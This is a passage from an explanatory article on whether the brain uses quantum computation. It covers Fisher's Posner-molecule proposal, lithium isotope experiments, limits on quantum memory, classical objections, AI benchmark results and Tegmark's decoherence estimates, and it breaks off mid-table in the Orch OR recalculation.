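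Finally, the binding has to affect neurons. A neuron signals by emptying small sacs of chemicals, such as glutamate, into the gap between it and the next cell. When it takes a sac back in, it also takes in some of the surrounding fluid, which may contain Posner molecules. The inside of the sac turns acidic and dissolves them. Fisher suggests that a transport protein then moves the phosphates into the cell, where they form new Posner molecules. If two of these bind and later dissolve, they release 18 calcium ions. Calcium triggers the release of more glutamate, which makes the next neuron more likely to fire. Entangled molecules in distant neurons would therefore correlate the firing of those neurons.

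Correlated firing alone is not computation. Entanglement cannot carry messages, so nothing that happens to the molecules in one neuron can change how often the other neuron fires. The correlation shows up only when someone compares the two neurons' firing records. To solve a problem, the brain would also have to put the spins through a suitable sequence of operations. Yunger Halpern and Crosson studied which operations Posner molecules would allow, and left open whether these are enough to run every quantum computation.

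### How long the entanglement could last

Fisher's estimate for Posner molecules assumes that the main disturbance comes from hydrogen nuclei in the surrounding water. Their magnetic fields would turn a phosphorus spin about 10³ times a second. But the molecule tumbles about 10¹¹ times a second, so the disturbances come from constantly changing directions and mostly average out. The coherence time is then roughly

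t ≈ f_tumble / f_field² = 10¹¹ / (10³)² = 10⁵ seconds

or about a day. Fisher and his colleagues later raised the estimate to 21 days.

The chemists Player and Hore (2018), in *Posner qubits*, found a stronger disturbance inside the molecule. Each phosphorus nucleus has five phosphorus neighbours about half a nanometre away, and their magnetic fields limit the lifetime of entanglement between two molecules to about 37 minutes. This upper bound assumes rigid molecules tumbling freely in pure water. Anything that slows the tumbling, such as a thicker fluid or contact with a protein, shortens the lifetime. Dissolved oxygen, which is magnetic, would also disturb the spins, and a Posner molecule might exchange an entangled phosphate for an ordinary one from the fluid.

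In *The Biological Qubit*, Agarwal, Kattnig and colleagues (2022) dropped the assumption that the molecule is rigid and symmetric. Their earlier simulations had shown that a Posner molecule constantly changes shape and rarely has the symmetry that Fisher's proposal needs. For 102 of these shapes, they calculated how long a pair of nuclei, one in each of two molecules, would stay entangled. The pair starts with a 100% probability of being in the singlet state and counts as entangled while that probability is above 50%. In 95% of the shapes, the pair lost its entanglement within a second. In a few shapes the entanglement briefly returned, in one case after 119 seconds.

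Most of this rapid loss happens because the entanglement spreads from the original pair to the other ten nuclei. Player and Hore had seen the same spreading in their symmetric model and noted that entanglement among more than two spins might persist. Since Fisher's readout uses a collective property of all six spins in a molecule, the spreading alone might not make it fail. The irregular shape is a more direct problem, because pseudospin is clearly defined only for a molecule that looks the same after a third of a turn.

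Agarwal and colleagues also simulated a smaller cluster with six calcium ions and four phosphates. It preserved entangled spins for hundreds of seconds, whatever its symmetry, mainly because each nucleus has fewer neighbours to interact with. They suggest this cluster suits the role better, but nobody had yet investigated whether it exists in the body. It would also need its own readout mechanism.

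These lifetimes all come from calculations, but direct measurements exist for pyrophosphate, the molecule that supposedly supplies the entangled pairs. *Limits of the quantum cognition hypothesis* (2022) combined simulations with nuclear magnetic resonance, which detects nuclear spins. It found that rapid rotation of the phosphate groups limits how long the singlet lasts in weak magnetic fields.

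### Lithium experiments

Lithium, a standard treatment for bipolar disorder, offers an indirect test. Calculations suggest that two lithium ions could replace the calcium ion at the centre of a Posner molecule. Natural lithium is 92.5% lithium-7 and 7.5% lithium-6, isotopes with almost identical chemistry but different nuclear spins. Lithium-7 is much more sensitive to electric fields. In water its spin stays coherent for about 10 seconds, compared with up to five minutes for lithium-6, so it should disturb nearby phosphorus spins more. If the isotopes affect the brain differently, the reason could be nuclear spin, but it could also be mass, since lithium-7 is about a sixth heavier.

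Fisher says that a rat experiment from 1986 drew him into the subject. Sechzer and colleagues gave four groups of female rats purified lithium-6, purified lithium-7, ordinary lithium or no lithium, for ten days before pregnancy and throughout it. Mothers on lithium-6 were more alert than normal and mothers on lithium-7 less so. The review *Magnetic field effects in biology* (2022) notes that these findings were not quantitative. In 2020 Ettenberg and colleagues used ketamine to make rats hyperactive, as a model of mania. *Isotope-specific lithium bioactivity* (Delacour, Deline and colleagues, 2025) reports that lithium-6 reduced the hyperactivity more strongly and for longer than lithium-7, although blood levels were similar.

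Similar levels in the blood do not guarantee similar levels in the brain. The same review lists an older study in which the cerebral cortex of rats accumulated about 1.5 times as much lithium-6 as lithium-7. The animals given lithium-6 may simply have had a higher dose in the brain. That would fit with lithium-6 being more toxic to mice, with a lethal dose of 13.2 milliequivalents per kilogram, compared with 15.9 for lithium-7.

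In *Lithium isotopes differentially modify mitochondrial amorphous calcium phosphate cluster size distribution*, Deline, Straub and colleagues (2023) tested whether lithium-6 and lithium-7 affect mitochondria differently. Mitochondria supply cells with energy and store calcium as calcium phosphate. The team put mitochondria from mice into lithium solutions, added calcium every ten minutes, and measured how much they absorbed. In liver mitochondria, the isotopes had different effects at both 125 millimolar (10 samples) and 1 millimolar (12 samples). In brain mitochondria, they differed at 125 millimolar (5 samples) but not at 1 millimolar (9 samples). This negative result matters most for psychiatry, because doctors aim for about 1 millimolar of lithium in patients' blood. Lithium-7 had the larger effect on mitochondria, whereas lithium-6 had the larger effect on hyperactive rats, and nobody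 has explained how one would lead to the other.

Deline and colleagues exposed mitochondria, nerve endings and cultured cells to mixtures of the two lithium isotopes, and neither isotope accumulated more than the other. This suggests that any difference in their effects arises after the lithium has entered, rather than from unequal uptake. The result doesn't settle the question for whole animals, where lithium must first cross from the blood into the brain.

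The simplest experiments use no living material. Straub, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence for a possible quantum effect*, mixed calcium, phosphate and one lithium isotope in water at body temperature. They shone a laser through the mixture for five minutes to follow the growth of calcium phosphate particles, and averaged five trials for each condition. At pH 7.4, the isotopes gave the same result. At pH 8.1, the average particle size was still the same, but the lithium-7 solution scattered more light, which indicates that it contained more large particles. The effect appeared only within a narrow pH range, and the lithium concentration was 250 times the clinical level.

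Fisher co-authored this study, and his theory offers an explanation. Two Posner molecules whose pseudospins do not add up to zero cannot bind until their spins lose coherence. Lithium-7 would make the spins lose coherence sooner, so more molecules would bind and more large particles would form. Straub and colleagues call this mechanism speculative but say other explanations are hard to find. They checked that both isotopes enter the particles in similar amounts, and they found lithium close enough to phosphorus for the spins to interact. However, Deline and colleagues found that lithium did not change the ratio of calcium to phosphate, which should fall if lithium replaces the central calcium ions. The lithium may sit between the clusters, or there may be too little of it to change the ratio detectably.

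Even if the explanation is right, it concerns the spins within individual molecules. It would support Fisher's binding rule, but his quantum computer requires separate molecules to be entangled, which the experiment did not test.

### Missing links

According to Agarwal and colleagues, nobody has unambiguously observed an isolated Posner molecule, even in the laboratory. In *Spin quantum computing, spin quantum cognition* (2025), Adams and Petruccione add that experiments have not yet confirmed long-lived coherence or any entanglement that affects how the brain works. They also find no convincing mechanism for the readout, since it seems to depend on a symmetry the molecule may lack.

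The steps inside neurons are just as uncertain. The transport protein Fisher relies on can carry phosphate into frog eggs, but he only proposes that it also moves phosphate out of the sacs in neurons. Delacour and colleagues point out that nobody has tested in living neurons whether the isotope effect on mitochondria changes nerve signals.

Fisher proposed a direct test of entanglement. An experimenter would use the enzyme to make phosphate pairs, let them form Posner molecules, and divide the liquid between two containers. Acid would then dissolve the molecules that had bound, and a fluorescent dye would flash in response to the released calcium. Entanglement should make the flashes in the two containers coincide more often than they would by chance. Ordinary correlations left over from the preparation might do the same, so the experiment would need a control, such as repeating the test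 with calcium-43, whose nuclear spin should destroy the coherence.

### The claim of exponential memory

A separate argument for a quantum brain is that quantum computing could give it more memory. In *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported* (2025), the neuroscientist Michael Wiest defends Orch OR, but his argument about memory needs only ordinary quantum computing. A hundred neurons that each either fire or stay silent have 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations, but a Hopfield network, a standard classical model of memory, can reliably store only 15 or 20 patterns in 100 neurons. Wiest cites a quantum design, based on Grover's search algorithm, whose capacity grows exponentially, and suggests that this could help explain how much people remember. He calls this circumstantial evidence.

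The quantum design stores patterns as a superposition. With n qubits, each pattern is a string of n zeros and ones, and a superposition can include up to 2ⁿ of them. But including a pattern in a superposition is different from being able to retrieve it. In 1973 the mathematician Alexander Holevo proved a limit on retrieval. Suppose someone chooses message x with probability p_x and stores it by preparing n qubits in the state ρ_x. The information I that any measurement can recover about the message satisfies

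I ≤ S(ρ) − Σ p_x S(ρ_x) ≤ n bits

Here ρ is the average of the states ρ_x, and S is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The entropy of n qubits is between 0 and n bits, which gives the second inequality. So 100 qubits can return at most 100 bits, even though their state has 2¹⁰⁰ amplitudes. The limit still holds if they are entangled with other qubits, as long as those qubits are included in the total.

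By this measure, the Hopfield network can hold up to 1,500 bits in its fifteen 100-bit patterns, 15 times what 100 qubits could return. It stores the patterns in the strengths of its 4,950 connections, so counting only its neurons understates its hardware.

Qubits would have little storage advantage over classical bits even if people only ever recall one piece of information at a time, rather than everything at once. Ashwin Nayak, a computer scientist, showed in 1999 that if n qubits store m arbitrary bits so that a user can recover any one of them with 90% reliability, n must be at least about 0.53m. A million bits would need over half a million qubits, so the saving is less than half, and classical codes that tolerate the same errors can save nearly as much.

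Loading the memory is also slow, because a device has to process each unrelated pattern it stores. Storing m such patterns takes at least m steps, so storing 2¹⁰⁰ is not feasible. A device can quickly prepare some enormous superpositions, such as an equal combination of all 2¹⁰⁰ strings, but only because a short rule describes them, and a classical computer can store that rule. A memory that contains every possible string also cannot distinguish what a person has experienced from what they have not.

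Recall is also a problem, because measuring the superposition produces one pattern and destroys the rest, and the no-cloning theorem rules out backup copies of an unknown state. The brain would have to reload the memory from some other record, which would then be the real long-term store. People also remember things for decades, while even Fisher's most generous estimate of how long coherence lasts is weeks. A quantum computer might search or process information faster, but that would not let it remember more.

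Wiest also points to psychology experiments in which people's answers depend on the order of the questions, a pattern that the equations of quantum probability predict well. Psychologists call this work "quantum cognition" too, but it describes behaviour and gives little evidence about the physical processes behind it. An ordinary computer can calculate with the same equations, and Wiest accepts that classical neural networks might explain the results.

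### What a quantum brain would mean for building one

If Fisher is right, the brain is proof that a quantum computer can work in warm, wet tissue. Engineers would then need hardware that exploits coherence, but they would know that such hardware is physically possible. His hypothesis would therefore undermine the claim that quantum effects make brain-like computation impossible to build. Fisher suggests that his chemistry might lead to a quantum computer in a liquid.

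Engineers are already working with the same qubit. In 1998 the physicist Bruce Kane proposed a quantum computer made of phosphorus atoms embedded in silicon. Adams and Petruccione compare the two designs:

| | Kane's computer | Fisher's brain |
|---|---|---|
| Qubit | Spin of a phosphorus nucleus | Spin of a phosphorus nucleus |
| Protection | Purified silicon, whose nuclei have no spin | Calcium and oxygen, whose nuclei almost never have spin |
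| Source of entanglement | Electrons of neighbouring phosphorus atoms | An enzyme that splits singlet pairs |
| Readout | Transfer to an electron, then detection of its charge | Binding of Posner molecules, then calcium release |

Nuclear spins in silicon have stayed coherent for over half an hour, and experimenters have entangled electrons bound to individual phosphorus atoms. Building larger machines and correcting their errors remain difficult. If the brain works as Fisher proposes, these problems can be solved, though the solution might be hard to copy. Adams and Petruccione hope biology could supply ideas for better quantum hardware.

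Quantum computers can run the same computations on different kinds of qubit, just as classical computers can run the same programs on different chips. A cold, dry machine with enough reliable qubits could therefore run the same computations as Posner molecules.

Simulating a brain that used quantum effects might not require qubits. Two Posner molecules contain 12 phosphorus nuclei, whose joint state has 2¹² = 4,096 amplitudes. Player and Hore, and later Agarwal and colleagues, simulated such pairs on ordinary computers. Classical simulation would become impractical only if the brain entangled many molecules at once and its behaviour depended on the details of their joint state.

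## The view that the brain computes classically

Most neuroscientists accept that quantum mechanics explains the brain's chemistry but think it doesn't matter beyond that. They explain perception, memory and reasoning by the signals neurons exchange, which they treat as classical. They therefore reject premise 1.

*Is the Brain a Quantum Computer?* (Litt, Eliasmith and colleagues, 2006) compares the brain to a bird's wing. Feathers are mostly keratin, a protein whose strength depends on how its atoms bond, and bonding is a quantum effect. But a wing's shape, stiffness and strength are enough to explain how a bird flies. Atomic bonds would belong in the explanation only if they gave wings some special feature that mattered for flight.

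The analogy clarifies the claim but doesn't prove it, because some large objects do need a quantum explanation. In a superconducting magnet, for example, current flows without resistance because the electrons share a quantum state. The classical view therefore depends on evidence that the brain, like a wing, doesn't need such an explanation.

### Spikes, synapses and large numbers

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called *spikes*. At rest, the voltage inside a neuron is about 70 millivolts lower than outside, because pumps in its membrane move charged atoms, or ions, across it. If the voltage rises far enough, channels in the membrane open and let in sodium ions. Their positive charge raises the voltage further, which opens more channels, until the inside is about 30 millivolts positive. Within about a millisecond, the sodium channels close, and potassium ions flow out and restore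 the resting voltage.

Tegmark estimated how many sodium ions one spike involves:

N = Aε₀ΔU / (qh)

A is the area of bare membrane, ε₀ is the electric constant, ΔU is the change in voltage, q is the charge of one ion and h is the thickness of the membrane. The example nerve fibre is 10 centimetres long and a hundredth of a millimetre wide, and insulation covers all but a thousandth of its surface, leaving about 3 × 10⁻⁹ square metres bare. With ΔU at 0.1 volts and h at 8 nanometres, N is about two million, or roughly 10⁶.

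Random differences between individual ions mostly cancel when many ions cross a neuron's membrane. If a million ions each crossed at random and independently, the total would typically vary by the square root of a million, which is a thousand, or 0.1%. That would change the voltage by about a tenth of a millivolt.

These numbers are central to the argument of the neuroscientist Christof Koch and the physicist Klaus Hepp. In *Quantum mechanics in the brain* (2006), they write that brains obey quantum mechanics but "do not seem to exploit any of its special features". They name two operations that underlie information processing in the brain. Neurons generate spikes, and chemical signals cross synapses, the junctions between neurons. Both operations involve thousands of ions or signalling molecules, which diffuse through fluid or respond to a voltage that extends over tens of micrometres, and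 both would destroy any coherent state. Koch and Hepp conclude that spiking neurons can send and receive only classical information, and that a neuron is never in a superposition of spiking and not spiking.

This is strong evidence against quantum computing with spikes, but weaker evidence against Fisher's proposal, in which the quantum states belong to atomic nuclei and affect spikes only after a measurement-like step. A classical signal between two neurons doesn't rule out entangled molecules inside them.

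The same applies to Litt and colleagues' timing argument. They cite a review by Eliasmith, a co-author, which found that recording spike times to within about a millisecond captures nearly all the information the spikes carry. Finer timing is mostly noise, because synapses release their chemicals unreliably and in varying amounts, and spikes travel along nerve fibres with slightly irregular delays. Even in the barn owl's hearing, one of the most precise systems known, timing is accurate only to microseconds. By Tegmark's estimates, superpositions of ions or of microtubule excitations vanish millions of times faster than that. Superpositions of nuclear spins may last much longer, so Fisher's proposal depends instead on unconfirmed steps that connect those spins to neurons.

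### Biological and psychological objections

Litt and colleagues begin their biological argument with the conditions that quantum computers need. Most designs require extreme cold, and all require near-perfect isolation. The brain is warm and wet, and ordinary events such as a change of temperature or a moderate knock on the head would disturb a delicate quantum state.

Engineers can compensate for some disturbance with error correction. A classical computer can store three copies of a bit and take a majority vote. If each copy is wrong with probability p, the vote is wrong with probability

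3p² − 2p³

so an error rate of 1% falls to about 0.03%. The no-cloning theorem rules this out for an unknown qubit, so a quantum computer needs a more elaborate scheme, which spreads the information over entangled qubits and uses joint measurements that reveal errors without revealing the information. Litt and colleagues think it implausible that such a scheme evolved. Their argument shows how much a defender of quantum brains has to explain, but evolution has produced other mechanisms that nobody would have guessed.

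They also object that microtubules are too common to explain thought. Cells throughout the plant and animal kingdoms contain them, so the same reasoning would imply that carrots are conscious. Spindle neurons, by contrast, are unusually large cells that the paper describes as unique to humans and great apes, and species with more of them perform better on tasks that require self-control. But plants have ion channels too, and nobody concludes that ion channels are irrelevant to thought. A common component can do something special in the right arrangement, though a theory that relies on this must specify the arrangement.

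A better objection is that the brain shows no sign of the abilities that quantum computing would provide. A quantum computer could efficiently find the prime factors of a large number, which people are very bad at. An efficient method can also be slower than an inefficient one on small inputs. Litt and colleagues compare an efficient method that takes 9,000 × n⁷ steps with an inefficient one that takes 2ⁿ. The inefficient method takes fewer steps for every n from 2 to 53. Natural selection is therefore unlikely to have produced a fragile quantum computer for problems that animals rarely face or that are small enough to solve classically.

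The psychological argument concerns mathematical thinking and conscious experience, which Penrose and Hameroff believe ordinary neuroscience can't explain. Litt and colleagues reply that Gödel's theorem doesn't make mathematical insight non-computable, and that theories based on neurons already explain parts of consciousness. They don't claim to have proved quantum explanations impossible, but they argue that anyone who proposes one must find something that quantum computing can explain and neural activity can't. This demand is reasonable for an ability such as mathematical thinking, but it settles less about consciousness, because no theory based on neurons yet explains why there is something it is like to be a person.

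### Replacing quantum events with random numbers

Large numbers don't cancel the effect of every quantum event. Litt and colleagues acknowledge that a neuron close to its threshold may fire because a single ion channel happened to open. If quantum physics affects when that channel opens, a quantum event has affected whether the neuron fires.

Suppose the channel is in a superposition of open and shut, with amplitudes a and b. The surrounding water and ions pick up the difference almost at once, and the superposition decoheres. The probability that the neuron fires is then

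P(fires) = |a|² × P(fires if open) + |b|² × P(fires if shut)

If the channel is open with probability |a|² = 0.3, and the neuron fires 90% of the time with the channel open and 10% of the time with it shut, the neuron's total chance of firing is 0.27 + 0.07 = 34%. While the channel was coherent, the formula could have contained a further term, which quantum computers exploit, that depended on how the two amplitudes combined. After decoherence, only ordinary probabilities remain, so a program can draw a random number between 0 and 1, treat the channel as open if the number is below 0.3, and make the simulated neuron fire as often as the real one.

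Tegmark therefore concluded that a random number generator with the right statistics can replace whatever quantum randomness affects the brain. If noise in neurons depends on what happened earlier, for example, the program would have to keep a record of past events. The program doesn't need a quantum computer, and an ordinary chip can take random numbers from the heat noise in its own circuits.

The physicist Yukinari Kurita disputes this view in *Indispensable Role of Quantum Theory in the Brain Dynamics* (2004). He accepts that decoherence prevents neurons from working as a quantum computer, but argues that decoherence is necessary but not sufficient for classical behaviour. It doesn't explain why an observer sees one definite outcome, or where in the brain this happens. The brain interprets its own activity, so no outside observer can settle the matter.

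Decoherence alone doesn't solve the measurement problem, as Kurita says, but every standard interpretation of quantum mechanics gives the same probabilities for what the neuron does next. They differ on whether the other outcome also occurs in another branch of the universe, which doesn't affect what a person can say or do in this one.

### Chaos and amplification

In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow exponentially. If two copies of the system start with a small difference δ₀, the difference after time t is roughly

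δ(t) = δ₀e^(λt)

until it is as large as the system allows, where λ is the rate of growth. Suppose differences in a network of neurons doubled every 10 milliseconds. A difference of one part in ten billion would reach full size after 33 doublings, or a third of a second. A single quantum event could then decide which of two words a person says.

The neuroscientist Peter Jedlicka thinks the brain may amplify quantum fluctuations. In *Revisiting the Quantum Brain Hypothesis* (2017), he points to *neuronal avalanches*, bursts of activity that spread from cell to cell. Small avalanches are common and large ones rare, a pattern typical of systems balanced between order and disorder. A network is most sensitive to small disturbances at that balance point, and changing the activity of one neuron has a small chance of setting off an avalanche. Koch opposes quantum theories of the brain but has conceded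 that chaos might amplify quantum fluctuations until they affect behaviour. Jedlicka acknowledges that direct evidence is missing.

Even if amplification happens, it doesn't turn the brain into a quantum computer. To change the firing of many neurons, a quantum event has to leave traces in millions of ions, and those traces destroy its coherence. Only one random result then spreads through the network. Chaos amplifies that result even if it is wrong, whereas a quantum algorithm makes wrong answers cancel. Jedlicka quotes the psychiatrist Jeffrey Satinover, who supports the amplification idea, as saying that quantum dynamics affects the brain's computations "not by producing classically impossible solutions" but by influencing which of many possible solutions the brain selects.

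Randomness can still be useful. A fleeing animal is harder to catch if its turns are unpredictable, and a search that sometimes jumps to a random place is less likely to get stuck. But any good source of randomness provides these benefits. Chaos amplifies heat noise as readily as quantum noise, and heat noise is larger in neurons. Randomness also cannot make a non-computable problem computable. If a machine that tosses coins gives the right answer more than half the time, an ordinary machine can try every possible sequence of tosses and choose the most common answer.

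Chaos limits prediction, so nobody could forecast a particular person's choices far ahead if they depended on amplified quantum events. Weather models likewise cannot predict whether it will rain on a given day next year, but they can produce realistic weather. Similarly, a machine with different random events from a person's could make different choices and still be just as capable.

Jedlicka also cites evidence that living things use quantum effects more directly, in photosynthesis, in the light-sensitive proteins of the eye and in birds' sense of magnetic fields. In Werbos's terms, these would be quantum devices. A protein in the retina might use coherence as it absorbs light, but the resulting signal still reaches the brain through ordinary ions and synapses.

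If the hypothesis is right, Jedlicka expects detailed classical models of neural circuits to fail to account for some of what people do, such as decisions that follow the equations of quantum probability. The physicist Jim Al-Khalili and the biologist Johnjoe McFadden propose that successful models would have to include coherence in ion channels and the effect of the brain's electric fields on them. A failed model would be weak evidence by itself, because it might have left out some classical detail. A model that succeeded only after someone added coherence would be much stronger evidence.

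### Quantum effects in transistors

Computer chips depend on quantum mechanics but still compute classically. Each transistor in a chip is a switch, and a voltage on one part, the gate, determines whether current can flow through a channel of silicon beneath it. Silicon can switch this way because quantum mechanics allows its electrons only certain ranges of energy.

Quantum mechanics also makes the switch leak. A thin insulating layer separates the gate from the channel, and electrons don't have enough energy to climb over this barrier. But an electron's amplitude doesn't drop to zero at the barrier. It shrinks exponentially inside, so the electron has a small chance of appearing on the other side, which physicists call *tunnelling*. For a barrier of thickness d, the chance is roughly

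T ≈ e^(−2κd)

where κ depends on the height of the barrier and the electron's effective mass. For silicon dioxide, the traditional insulator, κ is about 5.8 per nanometre. Removing 0.2 nanometres, about the width of an atom, therefore increases the leakage roughly tenfold, and thinning the layer from 2 nanometres to 1.2 increases it about ten thousandfold.

Chipmakers had thinned the gate's insulating layer to about 1.2 nanometres by the early 2000s. They then switched to insulators based on hafnium, which give the gate the same control over the channel with a thicker layer. Tunnelling also limits how short the channel can be. If it is only a few nanometres long, electrons can tunnel through it when the transistor is supposed to be off. Leakage wastes power and produces heat, so it limits how small transistors can be and how many fit on a chip.

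These limits affect the cost and speed of computing but not which problems are computable. A computer with larger transistors can run the same program and get the same answer, though it may need more chips, electricity or time.

The leaks also don't gradually corrupt the computation. In a circuit that runs on one volt, a gate might treat any input below 0.3 volts as 0 and any input above 0.7 volts as 1, and produce an output close to 0 or 1 volt. If leakage raises a 0 to 0.1 volts, the next gate removes the error. Litt and colleagues use this example to argue that quantum events can be essential to a machine's parts but irrelevant to what it computes.

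A digital chip forces its signals to 0 or 1 at every step, so it doesn't rely on coherence between one gate and the next. Doing this to qubits would ruin a quantum computation, because a qubit with amplitudes 0.6 and 0.8 is in a valid state, and forcing it to 0 or 1 would destroy the superposition.

Nerve fibres restore their signals in a similar way. Each patch of bare membrane regenerates the spike at full strength, so it doesn't fade with distance. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described neurons as logic devices that are either on or off, and showed that networks of them could perform simple calculations. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) traces artificial neural networks back to that model. Neurons are only partly like chips, since synapses vary in strength and the timing of spikes matters, but a classical program can represent these features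 too.

### What AI on ordinary chips can do

AI systems are a direct test of the claim that certain abilities require quantum computing, because they run on ordinary digital chips and their programs don't simulate microtubules or nuclear spins.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents' practical ability on freelance projects that clients had paid for. An agent's score is the share of projects in which its work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test in October 2025. In November 2026, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

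The agent still fell short on more than half the projects, but these failures are poor evidence that the remaining work needs quantum effects. In October 2025 the best agent failed 97.5% of the projects, and about 13 months later an AI on the same general kind of hardware succeeded at far more of them.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tests scientific judgement, which might seem a better candidate for something special about brains. It measures whether AI models can choose informative experiments and draw the right conclusions from them, using eight open-ended problems from AI research. The model designs each experiment, a separate coding agent runs it and reports the results, and the model decides what to try next. Every model uses the same coding agent, so the test measures judgement rather than programming skill. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of computing on an H100, a widely used AI chip,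 or after 120 hours in total.

Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and compared the models with the best human attempt. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient, so it needed less than half as much experimental computing to reach the same score. The estimate is imprecise because there were so few problems, but even at the low end of the 95% confidence interval (1.15 to 4.37), the model was more efficient than the best experts. Each model attempt cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's.

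By this measure, the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores have continued to double about every 14.6 months, so the recent gains are mainly in how quickly the models reach a good result.

These results bear on the original argument's hidden assumption that only quantum effects, or a faithful simulation of them, could produce the brain's abilities. The assumption is false for every task that an ordinary computer performs as well as a skilled person. It could still be true of other abilities, but its defenders would have to name one and explain why it is different.

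A human brain runs on about 20 watts, while a single H100 GPU can draw 700. Those who think the brain relies on quantum effects could still argue that these effects explain the difference, but the brain also has classical ways to save energy. Its neurons fire slowly and only when needed, and its synapses both store and process information, whereas a chip spends much of its energy moving data between memory and processor. Energy use is also different from computational efficiency, which computer scientists measure by the number of steps a computation takes.

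AI performance cannot show how the brain works, because different mechanisms can produce the same ability. A brain that used entangled nuclei to plan an experiment might choose the same experiment as Claude. AI does remove one reason for suspecting that the brain uses quantum computing, which was that no classical machine seemed able to do things like plan experiments. Whether the brain does use quantum computing depends on how long quantum states survive in living tissue and whether they affect neurons.

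## How long quantum states could last in the brain

A brain process can use a superposition only if the process finishes before decoherence destroys the superposition. Tegmark therefore compared how long a superposition would last with how long the process takes, both for neurons firing and for signals traveling along microtubules.

Tegmark suspects that some people confuse decoherence with the loss of energy, which is usually far slower. When a heavy grain moves through water, each molecule that hits it carries away a tiny share of its momentum but nearly all the information about its position. If the grain weighs a billion times as much as a water molecule, it takes roughly a billion collisions to slow it down but only one to cause decoherence. Part of a cell could therefore keep its energy for a long time without staying in a superposition.

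### A neuron that fires and doesn't fire

Tegmark first considered a neuron in a superposition of firing and resting. In the firing state, about a million sodium ions have entered the cell, while in the resting state they are still outside, some 10 nanometres away across the membrane. The superposition ends once anything in the surroundings carries information about where the ions are. Tegmark calculated how quickly collisions with other ions, collisions with water molecules, and the electrical pull of ions that don't collide would end it.

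A collision reveals an ion's position to within about the wavelength of the particle that hits it. Quantum mechanics gives every particle a wavelength, and for a sodium ion or water molecule at body temperature it is

λ = 2πħ / √(3mkT) ≈ 0.03 nanometres

where m is the particle's mass, k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. Since 0.03 nanometres is far less than 10, a single collision reveals which side of the membrane the ion is on. If each of N ions collides Λ times a second, the superposition lasts about

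τ ≈ 1 / (NΛ)

Collisions with ions would destroy a quantum state in roughly 10⁻²⁰ seconds, as would collisions with water. The electrical pull of the nearest ion would take about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds. A neuron's spike takes at least 10⁻⁴ seconds, which is at least 10¹⁵ times as long as the slowest of these processes.

Tegmark divides by the number of ions because each of the million ions is in a different place depending on whether the neuron fired, so a collision with any of them is enough to destroy the superposition. *Non-Equilibrium Quantum Brain Dynamics* calls this "a strange procedure", but even if only one ion crossed the membrane, Tegmark's estimate would be 10⁻¹⁴ seconds. The paper also objects that Tegmark used the mass of ordinary particles, whereas its own theory concerns collective excitations of water, which have a much smaller effective mass. This justifies a separate calculation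 for those excitations but doesn't change the result for sodium ions.

Supporters of Orch OR accept the result for neurons. In *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński agree that superpositions of firing and resting neurons are unlikely, and say that no current quantum theory of the brain relies on such superpositions.

Tegmark also concludes that even if some hidden part of the brain had long-lived quantum states, they would decohere as soon as that part communicated with neurons. This is a serious problem for the idea that a conscious perception is itself a superposition of firing patterns. It is less of a problem for a hidden quantum processor, because a quantum computer also works in isolation and loses its superposition when someone reads the result. Hameroff and Penrose propose that microtubules alternate about 40 times a second between isolated quantum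 computing and contact with the rest of the cell. The microtubules would need to stay isolated for up to 25 milliseconds at a time.

### Tegmark's microtubule calculation

Tegmark used an existing model of microtubules in which the electric dipoles of the tubulin proteins point one way along part of the tube and the opposite way along the rest. The boundary between the two regions, called a *kink*, can travel along the tube. Tegmark assumed that calcium ions attached to the tubulin give the kink about 940 times the charge of an electron.

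Suppose the kink is in a superposition of two places. It pulls on a nearby ion slightly differently from each place, so the ion starts to move differently in the two alternatives, and its motion carries information about the kink. The superposition lasts about

τ ≈ a³√(mkT) / (N g q² s)

Here a is the distance to the ion, m is the ion's mass, N is the number of charges on the kink, g is the constant in the law of electric force, q is the charge of an electron, and s is the distance between the two places. Tegmark set both a and s to about 24 nanometres, the width of a microtubule, and N to 1,000. For a sodium ion at 310 kelvin, √(mkT) is about 1.3 × 10⁻²³ kilogram-metres per second, and gq² is about 2.3 × 10⁻²⁸ joule-metres. Since a and s are equal, a³/s is simply a²:

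τ ≈ (2.4 × 10⁻⁸)² × (1.3 × 10⁻²³) / (10³ × 2.3 × 10⁻²⁸) ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ seconds

Tegmark rounds this to 10⁻¹³ seconds. A kink takes about 5 × 10⁻⁷ seconds to cross even a short microtubule. By this estimate, that is millions of times longer than its quantum state would last, so the kink would behave classically.

Some of Tegmark's simplifications lengthen his estimates of how long quantum states could last in the brain. He ignored collisions with water and counted only the nearest ion, although about a thousand others are almost as close.

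### The recalculation for Orch OR

Hagan and colleagues replied that nobody held the theory Tegmark had tested. They wrote that in Orch OR, each tubulin protein is in a superposition of shapes, whereas Tegmark had considered a kink in a superposition of positions. They used Tegmark's method with different inputs.

Their most important change was to s, the distance between the two alternatives. According to Orch OR, the atomic nuclei are displaced by only a few femtometres (10⁻¹⁵ metres), about ten million times less than Tegmark's 24 nanometres. The smaller the distance, the less it affects a passing ion.

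They also replaced the kink's charge with a dipole. They argued that Tegmark had confused the two quantities and had left out most of the charges on tubulin, which attract ions of the opposite sign. At a distance these charges largely cancel. A computer model of tubulin gave the protein a dipole moment p of 337 debye along the microtubule, or about 1.1 × 10⁻²⁷ coulomb-metres. A dipole's influence fades faster with distance than a charge's, so the formula becomes

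τ ≈ εa⁴√(mkT) / (3 g q p s)

apart from a factor of about one that depends on the angles. The new symbol ε is the *dielectric constant*, which measures how much the surrounding material weakens electric forces. It can be as high as 80 for water, and Hagan and colleagues chose 10 as a cautious value. They also put the ion closer, 14 nanometres from the centre of the tube, which shortens the time.

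Making these changes one at a time, with s at 2.5 femtometres, gives the following results:

| Change | Decoherence time | Basis for the change |
|---|---|---|
| None (Tegmark's inputs) | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ s | |
| Smaller separation | 3 × 10⁻⁷ s | An assumption of Orch OR |
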